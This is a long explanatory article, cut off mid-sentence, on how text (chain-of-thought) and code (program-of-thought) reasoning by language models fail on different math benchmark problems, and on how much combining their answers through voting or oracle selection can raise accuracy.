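# Text reasoning and code reasoning on math benchmarks: whether their errors differ and whether combining their answers raises accuracy

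## What are text reasoning and code reasoning, and how are they tested?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can solve a math problem in two basic ways. In text reasoning, the model works through the problem step by step in ordinary language and states the result at the end. In code reasoning, the model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and the output is the answer. Researchers usually call the first method chain of thought (CoT) and the second program of thought (PoT) or program-aided language models (PAL). The two methods often fail on different problems, so combining their answers might raise accuracy.

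### One problem, two solutions

Suppose that buses leave a stop every 12 minutes, starting at 6:35, and a passenger arrives at 7:50. How long is the wait? A text solution could run like this:

> From 6:35 to 7:50 is 75 minutes. Buses leave every 12 minutes, and 6 × 12 = 72, so the last bus left 72 minutes after 6:35, at 7:47. The next one leaves at 7:59. The wait is 9 minutes.

A code solution to the same problem, in the programming language Python:

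```python
first_bus = 6 * 60 + 35      # minutes past midnight
arrival = 7 * 60 + 50
interval = 12
elapsed = arrival - first_bus
wait = (interval - elapsed % interval) % interval
print(wait)                  # prints 9
```

Both solutions are correct. The `%` operator gives the remainder after division, and 75 % 12 is 3, so the last bus left 3 minutes ago and the next comes in 9. The second `%` handles a passenger who arrives exactly as a bus leaves, whose wait would otherwise be calculated as 12 minutes instead of 0. The text solution doesn't need this step because it deals with only one passenger on one morning.

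In the text solution, the model does the arithmetic itself, predicting "6 × 12 = 72" token by token, like the words around it. In the code solution, the model only sets up the relationships, and the interpreter does the calculation. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) make the same contrast with a bus problem of this kind in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*. They describe text as more concrete and flexible but prone to calculation errors, and code as computationally robust but prone to wrong formulas, such as using the division operator instead of the remainder operator.

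### Where the methods came from

Both methods date from 2022 and began as ways of writing a prompt, the text that a model receives as input. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples, with the intermediate steps written out, before each new problem. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tried, compared with examples that gave only the answers. The worked steps helped only at around 100 billion parameters; smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did with answer-only examples. To test whether the steps themselves mattered, the team also had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, or write the steps after the answer. Both changes left performance at about the answer-only baseline.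 Current models reason at length without worked examples because their developers train them to.

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) kept the worked examples but wrote the steps as Python, with variables named after the things in the problem. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, answered 72.0% of GSM8K problems correctly with code and 65.6% with text. Wenhu Chen and colleagues published program of thought in the same year, and "PAL" and "program of thought" now mean much the same thing.

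Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished writing it. They pointed out that one could also run the program piece by piece and feed the results back to the model. In this approach, called tool-integrated reasoning, the model alternates between text and code within one solution. On the bus problem, it might use code to list all departures between 7:30 and 8:10, then read the list and pick 7:59. In plain code reasoning, the model never sees the output, so it cannot recheck its work when the result is absurd, such as a wait of 40 minutes.

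Tool-integrated reasoning is now standard on the hardest tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a benchmark of research-level problems, lets a model think in words, run Python repeatedly, and submit an answer when it is confident. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar setup at MathArena, a mathematics evaluation platform where every model since August 2026 has worked inside its recommended coding software, with Python and the mathematics system SageMath but no internet. Scores from these tests therefore don't measure text reasoning or code reasoning alone.

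### Sampling, voting and pass@k

At each step of a solution, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw by making the chance of picking a token proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is the model's probability for that token and *T* is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.7 shifts them to about 88% and 12%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Each complete solution is called a sample, and at any temperature above 0, two samples can differ in both their reasoning and their answers.

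Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this variation by drawing many samples and returning the most frequent answer. Suppose that of 40 samples on the bus problem, 22 give 9 minutes, 11 give 3 minutes because they don't subtract the remainder from 12, and 7 give various other answers. Self-consistency returns 9 minutes, with a vote share of 22/40, or 55%. Many researchers treat the vote share as a measure of confidence.

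Voting can raise accuracy substantially. When Gao and colleagues drew 40 samples per problem from Codex at temperature 0.7, voting raised its GSM8K accuracy from 65.6% to 78.0% for text and from 72.0% to 80.4% for code, shrinking code's advantage from 6.4 percentage points to 2.4. A combination of the two methods therefore has to beat a vote among the same number of samples from one method, not just a single answer. There is some reason to hope that it can, since Saparkhan and colleagues observe that samples drawn at a high temperature often differ only in wording, so 40 samples may contain far fewer than 40 independent attempts. In their experiments, they take the first text solution and the first program at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.7, up to 40 in all.

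Pass@k is a more generous measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* samples is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each sample independently has a chance *p* of being right, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3, ten samples contain a right answer 97% of the time, although a vote may well pick a more common wrong answer. Real samples are not independent, and *p* varies widely between problems, so evaluators measure pass@k directly. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* trials, on an older version of the test with 48 problems, two runs of GPT-5 Pro under different set-ups each solved six problems (13%). Together they solved eight, for a pass@2 of 17%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a pass@10 of 38% for a later model. Someone who does not already know the answers needs a way to choose the right sample to get these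 gains.

### The benchmarks

A few sets of problems recur throughout research on text and code reasoning. From easy to hard:

- GSM8K consists of elementary and middle-school word problems. In one, Olivia has $23, buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much she has left. The numbers are mostly small; Gao and colleagues cite a finding that half of them are integers from 0 to 8.
- SVAMP also uses simple arithmetic stories, but its creators varied their structure to expose common mistakes in numerical reasoning.
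- MATH is a collection of high-school competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and related subjects. MATH-500 is a subset of 500 of them.
- The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, with two versions a year of 15 questions each. The median participant has historically solved four to six. Researchers use other contests, such as the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, in the same way.
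- The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets launched in 2023, runs public competitions on unpublished olympiad-style problems. Entrants have to work within a fixed computing budget, which makes the choice of how to spend samples a practical matter.

FrontierMath lies well beyond these. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and Tier 4 is its hardest section.

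### When do two answers count as the same?

These tests score only the final answer, so software has to find it and compare it with the reference answer. For text reasoning, the prompt usually specifies where to put the answer. For its *AIME* leaderboard, Vals AI instructs each model to reason step by step and put its answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame, and the evaluator extracts the contents. For code reasoning, the answer is whatever the program prints or returns.

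Comparing answers causes more trouble, because text and code can write the same number differently. If the right answer is one half, a text solution will often end in 1/2, while a Python program that divides 1 by 2 prints 0.5. Software that compares the characters treats these as different answers and marks one of them wrong. The effect can be worse in a vote. Suppose that in 40 samples, 12 text solutions give 1/2, 11 programs give 0.5, and 17 solutions of either kind give 1/3. One half has 23 votes and should win, but if the software compares characters, 1/3 wins with 17. A rule that accepts an answer when text and code agree would also count 1/2 and 0.5 as a disagreement.

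The usual remedy is to convert both answers into numbers or algebraic expressions and check whether their difference is zero. This matches 1/2 with 0.5 but not 1/3 with the rounded 0.3333333333333333, so the software also needs a tolerance. A loose tolerance can treat different answers as the same. For example, a tolerance of one part in a million matches 10,000,000 with 10,000,001. Answers can also differ in units or format, as with "9", "9 minutes", and "0:09".

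Text and code tend to write answers in different notations, so poor matching makes the two methods look more different than they are, which is a serious flaw in a study of whether their errors differ. MATH has this problem because its answers include fractions and roots, while AIME mostly avoids it because every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. MathArena long relied on a parser built on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, but as the problems got harder, the parser became brittle and needed more manual correction. In August 2026 the platform switched to a language model that judges whether two answers are equivalent. Dekoninck and colleagues report that this judge agreed with the true label for 99.65% of responses on all earlier editions of the platform's research-level question set.

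A solution can also reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions in which LaMDA 137B, a Google model, reached the correct answer, and found that two had done so by coincidence.

### How much room is left in late 2026?

Frontier models have almost no room left to improve on the standard tests. GSM8K and MATH no longer separated the leading models by late 2024. Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard closed to new models in January 2026 with a top score of 96.40%. GPT-5 scored 96.00% there but 99.4% at high effort on Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*. That gap is 17 problems out of 500, far more than separates the leaders on either list. Effort settings, prompts and answer matching can all produce differences of this size, so small gains on MATH-500 deserve little weight.

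AIME is also saturated. Vals AI stopped running new models on the 2024 and 2025 exams after Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 98.13% in April 2026. Vals AI asks each of the 60 questions eight times, so that score means 9 wrong answers out of 480. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that appears in many studies of text and code reasoning, scores 12% to 14% on the same questions, depending on the version. MathArena has retired all its competition benchmarks, including AIME 2026, because of saturation and contamination (the risk that a model has seen the problems in training). GPT-5.5 also scored 98% on the written proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, according to an earlier version of *Beyond Benchmarks*.

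Even FrontierMath Tier 4, where the best score was about 5% in July 2025, is nearly solved. In September 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. The revision came in June 2026, when Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. When a model misses only a few questions, some of the misses may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

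Newer questions leave models a little more room to improve. MathArena's ArXivMath consists of final-answer questions drawn from recent research papers. On the October 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 79.8%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights on the platform, 45.7%.

Combining two methods can only help where a model still makes mistakes. Saparkhan and colleagues tested mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Mistral-Large, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 on 500 problems from each of five benchmarks, including GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH. Models of that generation get enough of these problems wrong for a difference between text and code to show up. It is much less clear how far the results apply to a model that gets 9 of 480 answers wrong.

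## Why do the two methods fail on different problems?

Solving a math problem takes three stages: understanding the question, setting up the calculation, and carrying it out. A mistake in either of the first two is a formulation error, which leads to a wrong answer even if every later calculation is correct. A mistake in the third is an execution error. Code reasoning, unlike text reasoning, uses an interpreter for most of the third stage, so the two methods tend to fail at different stages.

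Take the bus problem again. Buses leave every 12 minutes from 6:35, a passenger arrives at 7:50, and the correct wait is 9 minutes. A text solution might subtract 6:35 from 7:50 and get 65 minutes instead of 75. Since 5 × 12 = 60, it would conclude that the last bus left 5 minutes ago and that the next comes in 7. The plan is right, but one slip in the arithmetic spoils the answer. In a program, Python does the subtraction and gets 75. But the model might write this:

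```python
wait = elapsed % interval
print(wait)                  # prints 3
```

Every calculation is correct, and the program runs without an error message. But the result, 3 minutes, is the time since the last bus, which answers a different question.

A text solution is probably less prone to this mistake, because it tends to include statements such as "the last bus left at 7:47", which make the next step obvious. A program can skip such statements and go straight to a formula. Code can also fail because the program has to run, finish in time, and return the answer in a usable form. If the model sets the problem up correctly but writes a program that crashes, that is an execution error too. Some mistakes don't depend on the method, because the same model reads the question either way and a confusing sentence can make both fail.

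### Making the numbers larger

In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested the execution stage by changing only the numbers. Their benchmark GSM-HARD takes the GSM8K word problems and replaces one number in each with a random one of up to seven digits. The story and the steps needed to solve it stay the same. With text, Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 20.1%. With code, it fell only from 72.0% to 61.5%. (Their results table has slightly different figures for GSM-HARD, 23.1% and 61.2%.)

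Large numbers could have hurt text reasoning by making the arithmetic harder or by confusing the model about what to do. A comparison of the text solutions to the original and enlarged versions of 25 problems found nearly identical reasoning in 16 of them. One problem asks for the price of a bag after a 5% discount, and in both versions Codex wrote that the buyer pays 95% of the price. For a $140 bag, it correctly gave $133. For a $3,921,772.07 bag, it gave $3,730,654.07, about $5,000 too much. Putting large numbers into the prompt's worked examples raised text accuracy only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

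GSM-HARD probably overstates code's advantage somewhat. Recalculating 1,319 answers by hand would have been impractical, so Gao and colleagues mostly took programs that had solved the original problems, inserted the new numbers, and used the output as the reference answer. They found no mistakes in the 25 programs they checked, but code still produced most of the answer key. Some of the new questions are also absurd. One describes a bumper-car rink with 75 cars in total, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the "correct" number of yellow cars is about minus 47 million. A program returns that number anyway, while a model reasoning in words may well treat the question as faulty.

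A year after these results, *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 64.7% on GSM-HARD with text and 77.6% with code. The gap had narrowed considerably, but text still trailed code by 13 points, compared with 2 points on the original GSM8K.

### Does the code help, or the interpreter?

Code could help because writing in Python leads a model to a better plan, or because the interpreter carries out the plan more reliably. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to separate these explanations by having Codex write a program and then state its output without running it. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 72.0% to 23.2%, close to the 19.7% that Codex scored with no reasoning steps at all. But this test was hard for the model because it had to give the final number straight after the program, without working out intermediate results as it would in a text solution.

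Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, ran a fairer comparison. They had models solve each problem in three ways:

- **Text:** the model reasons in words and may not use code.
- **Simulated code:** the model writes a program, works through it in words, and states the result.
- **Executed code:** Python runs the same program.

The model carries out the plan itself in both text and simulated code, but writes the plan down differently. Simulated and executed code use the same program and differ only in what runs it. The 40 tasks included arithmetic, searching and sorting, comparing strings, finding shortest paths, and hard optimization problems such as the traveling salesman problem. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted 1,113 problems three times each.

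Text reasoning scored 17.21%, simulated code 17.37%, and executed code 48.84%. The difference between text and simulated code could easily be noise (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61 percentage points). Running the program instead of simulating it added 31.47 points (interval 29.20 to 33.71), and all six models gained at least 23 points.

A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Let *c* be the chance that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it, *e* the chance that the model gets the answer wrong when it simulates a program that works, and *r* the chance that it gets the answer right when the program fails. Then:

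accuracy when executed − accuracy when simulated = *c* × *e* − (1 − *c*) × *r*

The first term, the share of cases where execution succeeded and simulation failed, was 33.08%. The second, the share where simulation succeeded and execution failed, was 1.61%. Since *c* was 48.84%, the models got the wrong answer from about 68% of working programs (*e*) and recovered from about 3% of faulty ones (*r*). The 1.61% is an upper limit on recovery, because a model may have ignored its program and answered directly from the question.

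On these tasks, then, code's advantage lies in execution. Writing the plan in Python did nothing measurable by itself.

However, this result may not apply to contest mathematics. The tasks in this experiment mostly state what to compute and are difficult because the computation is hard, whereas the hard part of a contest problem is often finding something to compute. Tong and colleagues limit their conclusion to algorithmic problems with checkable answers. They also prove, in a simplified linear model, that code is never a worse way to write down a plan than prose. But the proof assumes that prose contains the same relevant information as the program plus some irrelevant wording, which may not hold for word problems.

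Results also varied widely by task. On the six hardest optimization tasks, execution raised accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7%. On ten other tasks, including sorting and scheduling, all three methods scored zero. Any of these models can write a sorting program, so the instructions or the answer format may have caused the zero scores.

Stronger models seem to gain less from executing code. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with text, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code, so the gap between text and executed code shrank to about 11 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but these scores are hard to compare because they cover 330, 158 and 138 of the 350 problems.

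### Word problems and the setup stage

Word problems put more weight on the first two stages. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, whose main subject is a way of letting a model choose between the two answers, looked at 100 GSM8K problems that ChatGPT solved with only one method. Text was right on 50 of them and code on the other 50. The team sorted the causes of failure into five categories:

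- **Computation precision** favors code. Repaving 490 meters of street at $194 per meter costs $95,060, but a text solution gave $94,860.
- **Logical decomposition**, or breaking a problem into parts and keeping track of how they relate, also favors code. In one problem, eight clients each need a $5 pack of cloths. The text solution multiplied 8 by 5 to get 40 packs, then multiplied by the price again.
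- **Problem-solving flexibility** favors text. Seth is twice as old as Brooke, and in two years their ages will add up to 28. The text solution let *x* be Brooke's age, solved 3*x* + 4 = 28, and correctly made Seth 16. The program tried to calculate Seth's age directly from the 28 and returned 14.
- **Semantic understanding** favors text. Two pairs of heels cost $99 together, which is $5 less than a pair of boots. The text solution added the $5 and got $104, while the program subtracted it and got $94.
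- **Other causes** include redundant calculations and ambiguous questions.

This roughly fits the idea that text reasoning leads to calculation errors and code reasoning to misread problems, but there are exceptions in both directions. Counting 40 packs of cloths, for example, is a formulation error made in text reasoning. Code reasoning may have avoided it because the program stores the price in a variable named `cloths_cost`, which is hard to mistake for a number of packs.

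The mistake about Seth's age has more to do with the style of program than with code itself. PAL-style programs calculate forward from the known numbers, one line at a time, which is awkward when the problem describes the unknown only indirectly. A program can also state the equations and call a solver, as *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* (Jie, Luong and colleagues, 2023) does for a very similar problem about three people's ages.

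Zhao and colleagues picked 50 failures of each method, so their sample can't show which method fails more often. On GSM8K as a whole, the two methods had nearly equal accuracy, at 80.8% for text and 79.2% for code.

Code reasoning also depends on ordinary language. When Gao and colleagues replaced the meaningful variable names in their prompts with single letters, Codex's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for text reasoning in the same experiment. Adding comments that explained each line raised it to 69.0%. Python runs all these programs the same way, so the names and comments must help the model set up the problem. Jie and colleagues saw a similar effect in Galactica 6.7B, a small science-oriented model that they trained on each style of solution. It solved 69.3% of SVAMP problems with Python programs whose variable names came from the question, and 59.1% with programs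 that used abstract names and no comments.

### Which areas of mathematics suit code?

Gou and colleagues report that on the harder MATH benchmark, GPT-4 scored 42.5% with text and 51.8% with code, while ChatGPT scored 35.5% with text and 38.7% with code. Code's accuracy varied widely by subject. The table also covers ToRA-Code, a family of open models that the team trained to alternate between text and code. The table's last two columns show how many percentage points these models lost when the team left out the written reasoning and kept only the programs.

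| MATH subject | ChatGPT, code | GPT-4, code | ToRA-Code 7B without text | ToRA-Code 13B without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 62.7% | 73.9% | −4.0 | −3.4 |
| Counting and probability | 43.0% | 61.0% | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| Algebra | 45.4% | 59.1% | −9.3 | −10.2 |
| Number theory | 48.5% | 58.7% | −4.8 | −5.2 |
| Geometry | 23.2% | 38.0% | −8.6 | −9.4 |
| Intermediate algebra | 18.5% | 32.8% | −9.6 | −8.6 |
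| Precalculus | 19.2% | 29.3% | −16.3 | −15.3 |
| All subjects | 38.7% | 51.8% | −7.8 | −7.9 |

Code did worst in precalculus, intermediate algebra and geometry, but these subjects may be harder in general. The last two columns are better evidence of where code is a poor fit, because they compare models that differ only in whether they also reason in words. Leaving out the words lowered scores by 15 to 16 points in precalculus but by at most 3 in counting and probability. A plausible reason is that precalculus problems often need some rearranging before there is anything to compute, while many counting problems need little more than a correct list of cases.

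Solving a geometry problem with code takes an extra step, because the model must first turn the figure into coordinates or equations. *MathCoder* (2023) includes a geometry problem on which both methods failed in their typical ways. In the text solution, the model found the coordinates of three points correctly but miscalculated the area, and when writing the program, it misinterpreted the conditions. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) tested harder problems, from AIME 2024 and the olympiad-level benchmark OlymMATH. Letting a model run code as it reasoned helped substantially in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but only marginally in geometry.

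*SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025), however, reports that its prompt's gains over text on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, were largest in combinatorics and geometry. The prompt tells a model to write its entire solution as a program using SymPy, the symbolic algebra library, with checks on the result and comments that explain the steps.

One example suggests why. A triangle has sides 4, 6 and 8, with squares built outward on two of them, and the question asks for the distance between two corners of the squares. GPT-5-nano's program placed one side of the triangle on the horizontal axis, found the third corner by intersecting two circles, calculated the corners of the squares, and printed the correct distance, 2√10. One text method gave 12, and another gave a more complicated expression that was also wrong. Giving the figure coordinates turns the problem into algebra,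 which SymPy can do exactly.

Geometry without coordinates, which argues from angles and congruent triangles, remains difficult for SymCode, as do proofs by induction or contradiction and counting arguments that are hard to express in SymPy. A program can check only finitely many cases. For example, *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, so a program that tested only those 40 cases would miss that the pattern fails at *n* = 40, where the result is 41 × 41.

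### Programs that return nothing useful

Programs can get around a difficult formula by trying every possibility. For the bus problem, a program could start at 7:50 and move forward minute by minute until it reaches a departure time, then print 9 without doing the subtraction that caused trouble earlier. *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025) reports that twice as many programs used brute force or showed no real logic on MATH-500 as on simple word problems, and half as many were built on mathematical concepts. The programs without proper reasoning were at least as accurate as the others.

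Brute force becomes impractical when there are too many possibilities. Ten objects have about 3.6 million orderings, which a program can check in seconds. Twenty objects have about 2.4 × 10^18, and checking them all at ten million per second would take more than 7,000 years.

Still, Tong and colleagues found that 70% of the failures in their experiment were wrong answers from programs that ran normally. Another 12% crashed while running, 9% contained invalid Python, and 9% ran out of time. The mix depended on the model. Timeouts made up 32% of failures for Claude Haiku 4.5, while crashes made up 32% for the older Mixtral 8x22B. A model that can't program well may lose more from such failures than it gains from exact arithmetic. Gao and colleagues found that text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, solved 26.5% of GSM8K problems with text but only 8.6% with code. Its successor, text-davinci-002,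 did better with code, solving 65.8% compared with 46.9% with text.

The two methods also fail differently on multiple-choice questions. MathQA is a multiple-choice benchmark, and some of its questions contain mistakes. When Jie and colleagues trained Galactica models on it, about a third of the sampled programs returned no answer, often because the calculated value matched none of the options. Only 0.5% to 2.3% of text samples gave no answer, since the model tended to pick an option whether or not its reasoning led there. Part of text's score on MathQA may therefore come from lucky guesses. Jie and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5-turbo without further training, and it scored 60.6% on MathQA with text and 45.5% with Python. On GSM8K, which has no options to guess from, it scored 75.3% with text and 78.0% with Python.

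When a program returns no answer, the text answer may be wrong too. On MathQA, a vote among the 6.7B model's text solutions was right on 73.9% of the questions where at most 20% of programs returned no answer, but on only 35.7% of those where at least 80% did. The latter questions caused trouble for both methods, either because they were difficult or because they were flawed, but only the programs' missing answers revealed the problem.

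### How the mistakes change on contest problems

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also classified the mistakes that GPT-5-nano, a small 2025 model, made on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They compared SymCode with their best text method, tree of thoughts, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and drops the less promising ones.

| Text (tree of thoughts) | Share of failures | Code (SymCode) | Share of failures |
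|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mistakes | 41.4% | Misinterpreted problem | 56.2% |
| Faulty logic | 34.5% | Wrong use of the SymPy library | 31.3% |
| Other, such as unfinished solutions | 24.1% | Other, such as endless loops | 12.5% |

Arithmetic was still the largest source of errors in text reasoning, three years after GSM-HARD and on a test where the numbers are mostly small. With code, arithmetic no longer appears as an error category, and misinterpretation accounts for more than half of the remaining errors. Removing the arithmetic errors would raise that share even if the model misread no more problems than it did with text.

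The failure counts are also small. Tree of thoughts solved 51.7% of the problems and failed on 29, and 12 of those failures were arithmetic errors. SymCode solved 61.7% and failed on 23, but the percentages in the table fit a total of 16, so the classification may not cover every failure.

Code's advantage on these problems depended on exact algebra. When the team removed the checks and replaced SymPy with ordinary numerical libraries, accuracy fell to 48.3%, slightly below that of text reasoning. On the easier MATH-500, GPT-5-nano scored higher with step-by-step text (93.4%) than with SymCode (90.8%).

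Two example failures show how differently the methods can go wrong. When asked in text to count the rectangles inside a regular 12-sided figure, the model laid out a sensible plan but never carried it out, and instead gave 12, which it called the "standard conclusion" from the contest literature. In the code example, SymPy correctly returned two solutions, (12, 18) and (18, 12), but the next line tried to add the pairs as if they were single numbers, and the program crashed. A system that combines the two methods can detect that crash automatically and use the text answer instead. There is no such signal when a program is based on a misreading of the question, or when the conclusion of a text solution is made up.

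## How different are the errors, and how much could a perfect combination gain?

Text and code reasoning tend to make different kinds of errors, but they may still fail on the same problems. On a hard problem, text reasoning might contain an arithmetic slip while the code uses a wrong formula. Choosing between the two answers can't help in that case, because both are wrong. The gain from combining the methods depends on how often one is right when the other is wrong.

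### Counting the overlap

Zhao and colleagues published enough figures to work this out for GSM8K. They ran a March 2023 version of ChatGPT once with each method at temperature 0. Text was right on 80.8% of the problems, code on 79.2%, and at least one of them on 89.4%. Both were therefore wrong on the remaining 10.6%, and subtraction gives the rest of the table:

| | Code right | Code wrong | Total |
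|---|---|---|---|
| **Text right** | 70.6% | 10.2% | 80.8% |
| **Text wrong** | 8.6% | 10.6% | 19.2% |
| **Total** | 79.2% | 20.8% | 100% |

The 89.4% is the oracle accuracy, the score a selector would get if it picked the right answer whenever either method found it. No rule that only chooses between the two answers can do better. The oracle scores 8.6 points higher than text alone because only code solved 8.6% of the problems. Real selectors do worse, and the language model that Zhao and colleagues used as a judge gained 1.8 points.

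If the errors were independent, both methods would fail on 19.2% × 20.8% = 4.0% of problems, and oracle accuracy would be 96.0%. The actual shared-error rate is more than two and a half times as high. A correlation coefficient called phi (φ) puts this on a standard scale. If *q*ₜ and *q*꜀ are the error rates of text and code, then:

φ = (share both wrong − *q*ₜ*q*꜀) / √(*q*ₜ(1 − *q*ₜ) × *q*꜀(1 − *q*꜀))

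Phi is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two methods fail on exactly the same problems. For ChatGPT, it is (0.106 − 0.040) / 0.160, or about 0.41.

The same calculation works for the other models and for SVAMP, the set of simple arithmetic stories:

| Model and benchmark | Text | Code | Oracle | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GSM8K | 64.4% | 71.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% | 10.1% | 0.39 |
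| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 80.8% | 79.2% | 89.4% | 10.6% | 4.0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 94.6% | 94.0% | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| Codex, SVAMP | 77.6% | 79.6% | 87.7% | 12.3% | 4.6% | 0.46 |
| ChatGPT, SVAMP | 83.0% | 80.3% | 89.0% | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, SVAMP | 91.9% | 92.2% | 95.8% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.49 |

The oracle gain on GSM8K fell from 8.6 points with ChatGPT to 2.5 with GPT-4. Code solved nearly half of the problems that text got wrong (45% for ChatGPT and 46% for GPT-4), but GPT-4 got far fewer problems wrong with text. The gain can't exceed the error rate of the better method, so if that method scores 98%, the gain is at most 2 points.

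Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of GPT-4's shared errors. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for about a third of the 2.9%.

### How much of the gain is luck?

An oracle also benefits from having two attempts, whatever the methods are. Suppose that text and code are each right half the time, and consider two extreme cases:

- Text always solves one half of the problems and code always solves the other half. One attempt with each method gives an oracle accuracy of 100%, while two attempts with text give 50%.
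- Every problem is a coin flip for both methods. One attempt with each gives 75%, and so do two attempts with text.

In the second case, the oracle gain is 25 points, but code adds nothing that another text sample wouldn't. Measuring complementarity therefore requires comparing the oracle gain from combining the two methods with the oracle gain from running one method twice.

Zhao and colleagues ran this control for ChatGPT, though many accounts of combining text and code omit it. Their second text run, at temperature 0.1, scored 79.2%, the same as code. The two text runs had an oracle accuracy of 88.3%, a gain of 7.5 points, compared with 8.6 for text plus code. Phi was 0.48 for the two text runs and 0.41 for text plus code. Running text a second time therefore gave most of the oracle gain that adding code did.

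The first text run got about 253 of the 1,319 problems wrong. Code solved about 113 of those, and the second text run solved about 99. With samples of this size, a difference of 14 could easily be chance. The second text run may also be too weak a control. At temperature 0.1, a token with a probability of 80% is chosen about a million times as often as one with 20%, so the second run could differ from the first only where the model gave the top tokens similar probabilities. A more varied second run might have closed the gap if it was equally accurate.

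For GPT-4, the control was a second text prompt with more complex worked examples. It scored 95.1%, and an oracle combining the two text prompts reached 96.8%, 1.7 points more than the second prompt alone. An oracle combining text and code reached 97.1%, which is 0.3 points higher, or about four problems. The two text prompts' errors overlapped more than those of text and code (phi of 0.60 compared with 0.48), but the second text prompt was more accurate than code, so the two oracle scores were close.

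A little algebra separates luck from real complementarity. For a given problem, let *a* be the chance that text fails and *b* the chance that code fails. Two text attempts both fail with probability *a*², two code attempts with probability *b*², and one of each with probability *ab*. Then:

(*a*² + *b*²) / 2 − *ab* = (*a* − *b*)² / 2

Averaged over all problems, the left side is the oracle accuracy of a mixed pair minus the average oracle accuracy of the two unmixed pairs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if text and code have the same chance of success on every problem. Mixing helps to the extent that some problems favor text and others favor code. Measuring this properly requires two code runs and two text runs, but Zhao and colleagues' control covers only text.

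Another remedy is a stricter oracle. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how often a model corrects a wrong answer when it takes a different route through its internal layers, skipping or repeating some of them. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, two thirds of the routes that had looked successful failed when the answer options were reordered. The study therefore also ran every method a second time and gave it credit only if it was right both times.

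This rule lowers oracle accuracy from 75% to 44% in the coin-flip case above but leaves it at 100% in the case with real specialization. The rule is deliberately strict, since it also penalizes a method that is usually right but somewhat inconsistent.

### Are the errors almost uncorrelated?

Saparkhan and colleagues write that the error modes of text and code have "very low correlation", and use this to explain why agreement between the two is such a good sign. A phi of 0.39 to 0.51 is not "very low", but the two positions are easier to reconcile once it is clear what each refers to.

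Phi records only whether both methods fail on a problem, not how they fail or what answers they give. In the bus problem, text reasoning might give 7 minutes because of a subtraction error, and code reasoning might give 3 because of a wrong formula. This shared failure raises phi, but someone who accepts only matching answers would reject both. Errors can thus be correlated across problems while matching wrong answers remain rare. Similarly, the AIME failures that Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues sorted into types include arithmetic slips in text and misread problems in code, which are different mistakes but may well occur on the same questions.

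There is also a simple reason to expect a positive phi, which is that some problems are harder than others. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, spell this out for samples from a single prompt. The software draws each sample separately, so for any one problem the samples are independent. Across a whole benchmark, however, their correctness has this correlation:

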